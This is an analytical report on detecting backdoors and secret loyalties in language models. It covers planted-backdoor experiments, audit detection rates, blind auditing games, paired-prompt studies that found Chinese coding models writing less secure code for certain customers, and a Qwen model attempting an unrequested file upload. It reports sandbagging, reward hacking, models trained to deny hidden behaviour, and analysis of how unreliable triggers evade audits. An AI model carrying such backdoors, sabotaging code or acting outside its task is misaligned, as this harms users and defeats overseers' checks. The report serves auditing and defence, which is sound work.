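An audit can miss a backdoor even when it targets the right aim. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary chats, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. The resulting backdoors still fired on 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations. But when Petri audited the models, given both the principal and the condition, it drew out the payload in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 runs, respectively.

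Petri was testing the right situation, so the difference presumably lay in how its conversations were written. In their earlier post, Lamerton and Roger suggest three reasons why their models fired unreliably with Petri: small models may generalise poorly, the invented training data may have been too crude, and the refusals may have weakened the behaviour in unfamiliar settings. The figures are also very uncertain because each model had only 20 runs. By the rule of three, no firings in 20 runs is compatible with a firing rate of up to about 15%.

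This problem may be smaller for the coding backdoor because an auditor can copy a contractor's copyright notice exactly. Imitating a desperate extremist is harder, since there are many ways to get it slightly wrong.

### Untrained models that look loyal

Petri also drew loyal-looking answers from the original Qwen models. The rate for the smallest original was 70%, compared with 40% for its backdoored version. The payload is help with a harmful request, which a weak model will often give to anyone who pushes hard enough. The backdoored models' training included refusals that usually made them better behaved than the originals, so an auditor who only counted bad answers would have suspected the wrong model.

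The remedy is to repeat the audit with another politician's name in place of the principal's, as a matched control. Lamerton and Roger did this for the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, using Petri at the fifth level. The principal's conversations scored clearly higher than the others' on three of Petri's four scales for harmful behaviour. The static techniques gave similar results, with loyal answers in 18% of 50 attempts for the principal and 4% to 8% for the alternatives. When Petri was given the principal's name but not the condition, the principal's scores did not stand out.

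A buyer can run this comparison without a clean copy of the model, because every answer comes from the suspect one. But it works only if the tests set off the backdoor often enough for a difference to show.

### What a full sweep would cost

An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could try every plausible pair. Lamerton and Roger propose such a sweep, in which the auditor treats each pair as if it were the right one and then compares the firing rates. With 50 principals, 20 conditions and 20 runs per pair, the sweep would take 20,000 runs.

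Whether 20 runs are enough depends on how often the right pair fires.

| Firing rate for the right pair | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs per pair for a 95% chance of a firing | Total for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 27,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 15% | 4% | 19 | 19,000 |
| 3% | 54% | 99 | 99,000 |

The main models audited with Petri fit the first row, and the diluted model that fired in 3 of 20 runs fits the second. The other two diluted models could easily belong in the third.

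An audit takes even more work when wrong pairs also produce loyal-looking answers. Suppose each wrong pair produces such answers in 5% of runs, and the auditor runs every pair 20 times and investigates any that produces at least five. Two or three of the 999 wrong pairs would qualify by chance. The right pair would qualify 95% of the time if it produced loyal-looking answers in 40% of runs, but only 17% of the time if it produced them in 15%. If it produced them in only 3% of runs, it would not stand out from the wrong pairs.

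People also have to read the transcripts. Human readers could tell the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model from the original, but Petri's automatic scores did not consistently separate the two, even at the fifth level. Reading 20,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. An AI judge could reduce the number people need to read, but in the static audits a third of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

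Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force sweep prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list, and suggest using a threat model to decide which pairs to try first. Kwon and colleagues likewise call for testing a prioritised set of principals with matched controls. A government or a large company could manage 20,000 runs for a single model. But with 2,000 principals, the same sweep would take 800,000 runs, and each further unknown, such as the payload, would multiply that number again.

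An auditor of a foreign open-weight model can start with one principal, the developer's government. Testing 20 conditions for that principal takes only 400 runs. The auditor can then use the runs saved to investigate the victims and payloads, which are less certain.

A short first pass could also shorten the list, so that only the most suspicious principals are tested under the full set of conditions. In the main models, 150 static answers about the right principal produced between five and nine revelations, even without the condition. Asking the same questions about 50 principals would take 7,500 short answers. This would fail against a model that had learned not to confess, and it would have found at most one revelation in each diluted model.

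In their abstract for ICML 2026, Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box tests probably need to be combined with checks on the training data and on the model's internals. Of those two checks, a foreign developer's customers can do only the one on internals, for example by trying to recover the trigger from the weights.

### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The hidden behaviour was reward hacking, which means chasing a high score from a flawed grading system instead of doing what the graders wanted. But such an objective can show up in many ordinary conversations, so the result is weak evidence that audits would find a backdoor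 with a rare trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained all of them not to admit to it. The agent knew only that each model had some hidden behaviour, and it could make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. For the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

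The agent easily found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It had much more trouble with a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Of the 14 behaviours, this is the closest to a backdoor that responds to a kind of customer. Chatting with the model rarely exposed the behaviour. A tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories. The model had revealed its own trigger, much as the models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments did.

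Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis about a hidden behaviour is easy but coming up with the right one is hard, which is a good reason to start from a saboteur's likely aims. Their results also show that starting from the wrong aims can hurt an audit. When they gave the agent summaries of Petri conversations based on Petri's standard scenarios, many of which offer the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, the overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries tested the model themselves only about a third as often, and half of them used those tests to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

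The effect depended on how well the scenarios matched the planted behaviour. Success rose from 17 of 64 attempts to 41 for models that gave in to users who were wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for models that withheld information to protect animals. An auditor working from a list of aims should therefore keep some of the budget for open-ended exploration.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested the value of partial information more directly. They gave auditors two similar models, one of them compromised, and hints about what was wrong. One compromised model recommended Tide detergent when people asked about laundry. Given prompts on related subjects as a hint, the auditors found that it invented companies with Tide-themed names and that emoji could set off the promotion. Another compromised model claimed that incurable diseases had cures. When asked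 for a story about someone with cancer, as the hint suggested, it wrote more happy endings than its twin, but the auditors never worked out what it had learned. The paper concludes that auditors need some hint about the hidden behaviour to audit language models effectively. The models were small, and the auditors had a clean twin for comparison, which the buyer of a foreign model would lack.

Auditors who know exactly what to look for may still fail if the payload resembles an ordinary weakness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which some models deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors knew to look for this behaviour, and they did not need to find the trigger, since the payload appeared whenever the password was absent. After 160 person-hours, they classified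 one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the three normal ones, which the opposing team had given odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models, and training on a single worked example could restore an underperforming model's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved clean models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. Flawed code is similarly hard to interpret, since clean models also write it.

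In July 2026, the organisers of a weekend hackathon gave participants small models without revealing whom the models were loyal to. One participant's post, *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, reports that a model denied having any loyalty when asked, but treated one company more leniently than another in otherwise identical scenarios. The post is weak evidence because it covers one model and gives no rates. Another project, 2vane's *LoyalLens*, perfectly separated a loyal model from a control by their internal activity, but it needed a control trained on almost identical data.

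### What an unreliable trigger costs the saboteur

A backdoor that fires unreliably is harder for auditors to find but also less useful to the saboteur. In the earlier formulas, the firing rate q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance that the backdoor responds to it. If that chance falls from 70% to 3% in both tests and real use, the saboteur's safe range for q does not change, so the saboteur needs a trigger about 23 times as common to reach it.

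The victim would have to supply three triggering conversations for a 95% chance of at least one firing if the backdoor fires in 70% of them, and 99 if it fires in 3%. At the lower rate, a plan that needed the backdoor to fire at one particular moment would fail 97% of the time.

A backdoor that fires unreliably helps the saboteur only when the auditor's inputs are less like the training data than the victim's are. The backdoors in Lamerton and Roger's diluted models fired in more than half of the test conversations but almost never with Petri. Nobody has measured whether real extremists would sound more like the test conversations or like Petri's characters. If they sounded like Petri's characters, the backdoors would almost never have fired in real use and would have been almost useless to the saboteur.

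Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could make the loyalty fire more consistently. That would also make it more consistent for an auditor who tested the right pair. The attacker could instead choose a simpler trigger, such as a fixed phrase, but somebody would then have to deliver the phrase. The fixed-phrase backdoor in the same study fired every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%.

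## What have audits of Chinese models found by changing the stated customer?

Outsiders who audit a model released by Alibaba or DeepSeek can't check their findings against a known answer, as researchers can when they plant the backdoor themselves. They look instead for differences in the model's behaviour that would be odd in a model without a backdoor. They mainly use paired prompts, which are identical except for one detail, such as the named customer, so the auditor can trace a difference in output to that detail. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies published paired tests of Chinese coding models, and all three reported less secure code for some customers whom the Chinese government might regard as adversaries.

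*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the US government, gives a typical pair of prompts. One asks for an internal admin console with a list of features, and the other for the same console for a US government agency. The auditor sends each prompt many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and compares the flaws in the two sets of answers. Booz Allen warns in a technical appendix that most companies run each prompt only once when they vet a model, which tells them little about its average behaviour.

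The buyer doesn't need a clean copy of the model for this test. The auditor still has to choose which customers to compare, but can use the saboteur's likely aims as a guide.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibetan control system

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the largest of the three tests. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could have affected the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, it used a system prompt to tell the model whom the code was for, with 121 combinations of organisation and place, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent every prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, and had another AI model score the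 security of each answer from 1 to 5.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls that an increase of almost 50%, although the two rates give 43%. The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

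Some of the flaws were glaring. When CrowdStrike asked for PHP payment code for a bank in Tibet, R1 stored secrets in the program itself and wrote invalid PHP. Yet R1 described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working web app for Uyghurs in which anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Its websites for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

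### How many answers does such a gap need?

Each of the 121 combinations received 50 × 5 = 250 answers. R1 therefore wrote vulnerable code about 68 times for the Tibetan control system and about 48 times for nobody in particular. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

$$
n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}
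$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410. With 250 answers in each group, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size falls to about 59%, so a repeat of the study could easily miss it.

If Tibet made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, which would be fair evidence if this were the only comparison. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 combinations with the one that named nobody, and about six would pass the 5% test by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 120, which raises the number of answers needed to about 1,000 per combination. CrowdStrike doesn't say how it allowed for the number of comparisons. An example picked for being striking also tends to overstate the true effect.

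However, the formula doesn't account for the fact that every task appears under every customer, so an analyst can compare flaw rates task by task. If flaws occurred in only half of the tasks, for example, this comparison would cut the number needed from 410 to about 280.

The combinations also overlap. CrowdStrike's lists suggest that the 121 consist of 13 named organisations, plus every pairing of 12 kinds of customer with nine places or groups, where each of those two lists includes a blank. Tibet would then appear in 12 combinations with a total of 3,000 answers, enough to detect a gap of about three percentage points. If most of these showed more flaws than their counterparts without Tibet, chance would be unlikely to explain it, but CrowdStrike gives a rate for only one of the 12.

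### Qwen3-Coder and American customers

In May 2026, Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the stated customer was a US government agency rather than nobody in particular. MiniMax's and DeepSeek's scores rose less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

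Booz Allen has less evidence about insecure code than its number of trials suggests. It did 3,389 runs across all its experiments, according to its appendix, but because of refusals it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Those scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over many customers and tasks, with at most 15 repeats of any one scenario.

If a program written for no stated customer has one flaw on average, and flaws occur independently, about 15 programs per customer would be enough to detect a 130% rise in flaws. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 430, and a 5% rise about 6,400. Booz Allen's finding that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government is therefore well supported only for Qwen3-Coder, if at all.

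The headline comparison also changes more than the customer's nationality, because it compares an American government agency with an unnamed customer. A government agency may call for a different design, whatever its country. Booz Allen's list of customers includes a Chinese government agency, which would have been a better match for the American one. In some of its other experiments, the descriptions of the user were longer and differed even more. The American user worked on classified systems and had to meet named security standards, while the neutral user received no security guidance.

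Refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refuses the most sensitive tasks for one customer but completes them for another, the two sets of programs no longer cover the same tasks. For a separate set of 20 requests to build tools for US agencies, Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) gives average refusal rates of 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude.

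Those requests came in pairs that differed only in the adversary, such as one for a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group and one for a tool to detect a Russian group. This design usefully separates reluctance to help the United States from reluctance to act against China. Booz Allen reports in its appendix that every Chinese developer's model complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese version in all cases. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's average refusal rate of 8%.

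The third study changed less between prompts. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes tests by Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder thousands of times to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. Only the phrase naming the customer changed, and the model wrote 190 apps for each phrase. Hirundo then used BaxBench, a public benchmark, to run and attack each app.

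Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. The Japanese report *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026) gives the two rates as 70% and 59%. If those rates cover all 190 apps for each contractor, about 133 of the US contractor's apps and 112 of the Chinese contractor's were hackable. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, and the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. The formula requires about 290 apps per customer.

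Luria reports two other gaps. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that one logged-in user could see all the other users' secrets was 28% higher. When the prompt also asked for secure code, hackable apps were 27% more common for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, but the contractor's figure came from only 70 apps. The three headline gaps are based on different measures or comparisons, so Hirundo had several chances to find a large one.

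| Study | What its publisher sells | Comparison | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | Security software | DeepSeek-R1: control system in Tibet against no named customer | 250 each | 27.2% against 19% vulnerable |
| Booz Allen, tests in May 2026 | AI evaluation and government work | Qwen3-Coder: US government agency against no named customer | At most 15 repeats of a scenario | Vulnerability score up 130% |
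| Luria, October 2026 | A method for removing the behaviour | Qwen3-Coder: US against Chinese defence contractor | 190 each | 70% against 59% hackable |

All three companies gain if buyers worry about Chinese code. Booz Allen also recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default, and says it has invested in the skills needed to evaluate them. This is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

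### Judges, controls and repeats

CrowdStrike checked its AI judge against a person's scores for 85 answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Judging errors that are equally common for every customer make the gap between customers look smaller. For example, if the judge missed 9% of flawed answers and wrongly flagged 9% of sound ones, a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.2 points, the gap CrowdStrike reported.

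The judge's errors are more serious if they depend on the customer. An app for a Tibetan organisation may have the word "Tibet" in its page titles, and the judge, a language model, could react to it. If the judge wrongly flagged sound answers 10 percentage points more often when they mentioned Tibet, it would create a gap of about eight points even if the code were no different. The 85 checks could not reveal this because there were fewer than one per combination. Hirundo's attacks avoid the problem because each either works or fails, but they find only the kinds of flaw that BaxBench has exploits for.

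American models are a useful control, but comparing them with Chinese models provides limited evidence on its own. CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on two open-weight models from Western companies, though it reports their vulnerability rates only for prompts without a trigger. Claude wrote better code for the US government, so not every model reacts as Qwen3-Coder did. But Claude and Qwen3-Coder differ in size, training and general quality as well as in country of origin. A fuller test would also measure whether American models write worse code for Chinese customers.

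A better control would be a set of, say, 20 customers that nobody would want to harm. Any change of wording can alter a model's code a little, so the auditor should measure how much the flaw rate varies among these customers. If the suspected target were no different from them, it would have the highest flaw rate of the 21 only about 5% of the time. Booz Allen did include a football club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant among its stated customers. Lamerton and Roger used the same idea when they repeated their audit with other politicians' names.

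The studies partly repeat one another. Booz Allen used nearly the same wording as CrowdStrike for its system prompts, and both Booz Allen and Hirundo found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American customers. But the sizes of the effect don't agree well. If flaws occur independently, a rise from 59% to 70% in the share of hackable apps corresponds to about 35% more exploitable flaws per app. A 130% rise in flaws would have made about 87% of the apps hackable. The tests used different tasks, measures and comparison customers, which may explain the discrepancy, but the 130% figure is not an established property of the model.

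Neither CrowdStrike's report nor Booz Allen's includes a response from the developers whose models it tested. A denial would prove little, but a developer could publish earlier checkpoints, which would show when in training the gap appeared.

### Sabotage, political training or context?

The measured gaps look small for deliberate sabotage. A backdoor that added a flaw every time it fired would have to spoil only about 10% of otherwise sound answers to produce CrowdStrike's gap, and 27% to produce Hirundo's. Qwen3-Coder's apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable 59% of the time, so anyone who wanted to break into an American customer's app had a good chance without a backdoor.

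The behaviour was also badly hidden. A customer would soon notice invalid PHP, and R1 openly refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. A saboteur would do better to supply code that appeared to work. But Tibetan and Uyghur organisations are plausible targets for Chinese intelligence, and a saboteur trying to keep errors within the normal range would increase them only modestly. The evidence makes deliberate sabotage less likely but does not rule it out.

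CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that the behaviour is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to follow them may come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. It might then behave badly in general when those words appear, and so write careless code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for wider misbehaviour caused by narrow training.

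This explanation fits Tibet and Falun Gong better than it fits an American defence contractor, but rules about military work could have a similar effect. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax's written reasoning quoted an instruction not to assist with military systems. The model then wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. One example can't show that the conflict caused the bugs, but it suggests how a content rule could damage code without anyone intending it.

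Hirundo offers the most direct evidence for the political explanation. It retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Luria reports that none of the three gaps remained afterward, and that the model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as before. But any retraining might disturb such a gap, and gaps barely distinguishable from chance tend to shrink when measured again. Hirundo could test for both effects by giving another copy of the model the same amount of retraining on an unrelated subject.

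Luria says the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so any real difference between the customers must come from the weights. But a planted backdoor, a side effect and an accident of the training data would all be in the weights, so this does not help an auditor tell which one caused the difference.

Ordinary sensitivity to context can change a model's code without any political cause. The training data may contain worse code from some kinds of organisation, or the named customer may lead the model to choose a different software library. Such effects should also appear for harmless customers, so testing 20 of them would help to distinguish this explanation from the other two. A side effect of political training should also appear when the prompt contains politically sensitive words but the customer has no value to an intelligence service.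 Sabotage should be more likely for more valuable targets and should produce flaws that an outsider can exploit.

None of the three studies shows that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and Booz Allen says it has no proof of this. A buyer can reject a model that writes worse code for the buyer's organisation without such proof.

### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behavior that looked much more like a backdoor. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a storage site in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

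In *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. It instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to send a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address, but the upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Even at that rate, a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could have up to 100 such calls.

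Several details point to a training quirk. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the upload contained only a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just collected. When Franzen queried the storage site afterwards, it did not exist, although it might have existed during the test. According to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German trade report, the likely cause is training in Alibaba's own test environments, where the model may have learned to save files to Alibaba's storage, a habit it may occasionally repeat elsewhere.

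Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays an interview in which Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training. It also mentions an initial sceptic who reviewed Cohere's records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

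When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Any trigger in the prompt was present both times, so a reliable backdoor should have fired twice. But one normal result can't rule out a backdoor that fires only some of the time. By the rule of three, Cohere would need about 100 repeats, all with normal results, to show that this prompt set off the behaviour less than 3% of the time.

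To study such a rare event, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and let it write the rest hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of these completions included an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. At one step, adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. The supplied text steered the model so strongly that these figures are weak evidence of how often it would do such things unprompted. KIberblick reports that the 64 addresses the model produced also included some belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

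Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's. It published no results for other models under the same conditions, so its findings don't show whether other developers' models also sometimes send files to their makers' cloud services. Alibaba had not answered Franzen's request for comment when the article appeared.

Using paired prompts to learn whether the upload depends on the customer would take many calls. If the model attempted it once in 100,000 calls for one customer and twice for another, detecting the difference would take about 2.4 million calls for each. A monitor can recognise a payload like this one from a single attempt, so it takes far less effort to block all outgoing connections that a task does not need and log the attempts.

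### What the US government has tested

A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party draws on this kind of research. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, received classified briefings and reviewed published studies. One finding is that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The methods they describe include no experiments on models, so the report is not a further replication of the results above.

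The committees also cite an assessment by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The assessment identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities so far. This kind of evaluation measures how well a model can attack a system when asked. It does not test whether the model writes worse code for an American contractor than for anyone else, which could be true or false whatever its hacking score.

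### What a paired test can catch

Testing for natural triggers tied to obvious targets takes relatively few model answers. An auditor could compare five suspected targets with 20 harmless customers by collecting 1,000 answers for each, or 25,000 in all. CrowdStrike collected more than that for every model. The auditor should choose the main comparison before seeing the results and, where possible, judge the code by whether working attacks succeed against it.

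A subtle or unreliable backdoor takes far more answers to detect. Suppose a model writes flawed code 19% of the time and a backdoor adds a flaw whenever it fires. If it fires on one in ten of a contractor's requests, an auditor will probably detect it with about 410 answers for each stated customer. If it fires on one in a hundred, the auditor needs about 37,000 for each.

All three studies name the customer in the system prompt, but a real contractor's coding agent may see the name only in copyright notices and file paths. A backdoor could respond to those and ignore the name in the system prompt, or a model might treat a bare sentence naming the customer as a sign of a test. Auditors can make the tests more like real use by giving the model two copies of the same codebase, one with a contractor's notices and naming style and one with a games company's.

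Testing more of these prompt pairs won't reveal a backdoor triggered by a secret password, because neither prompt contains the password. A null result is therefore evidence against a backdoor that responds to the customers and markers the auditor tried and fires often enough for the sample to detect. It is almost no evidence against a backdoor whose trigger would come from an insider or an email.
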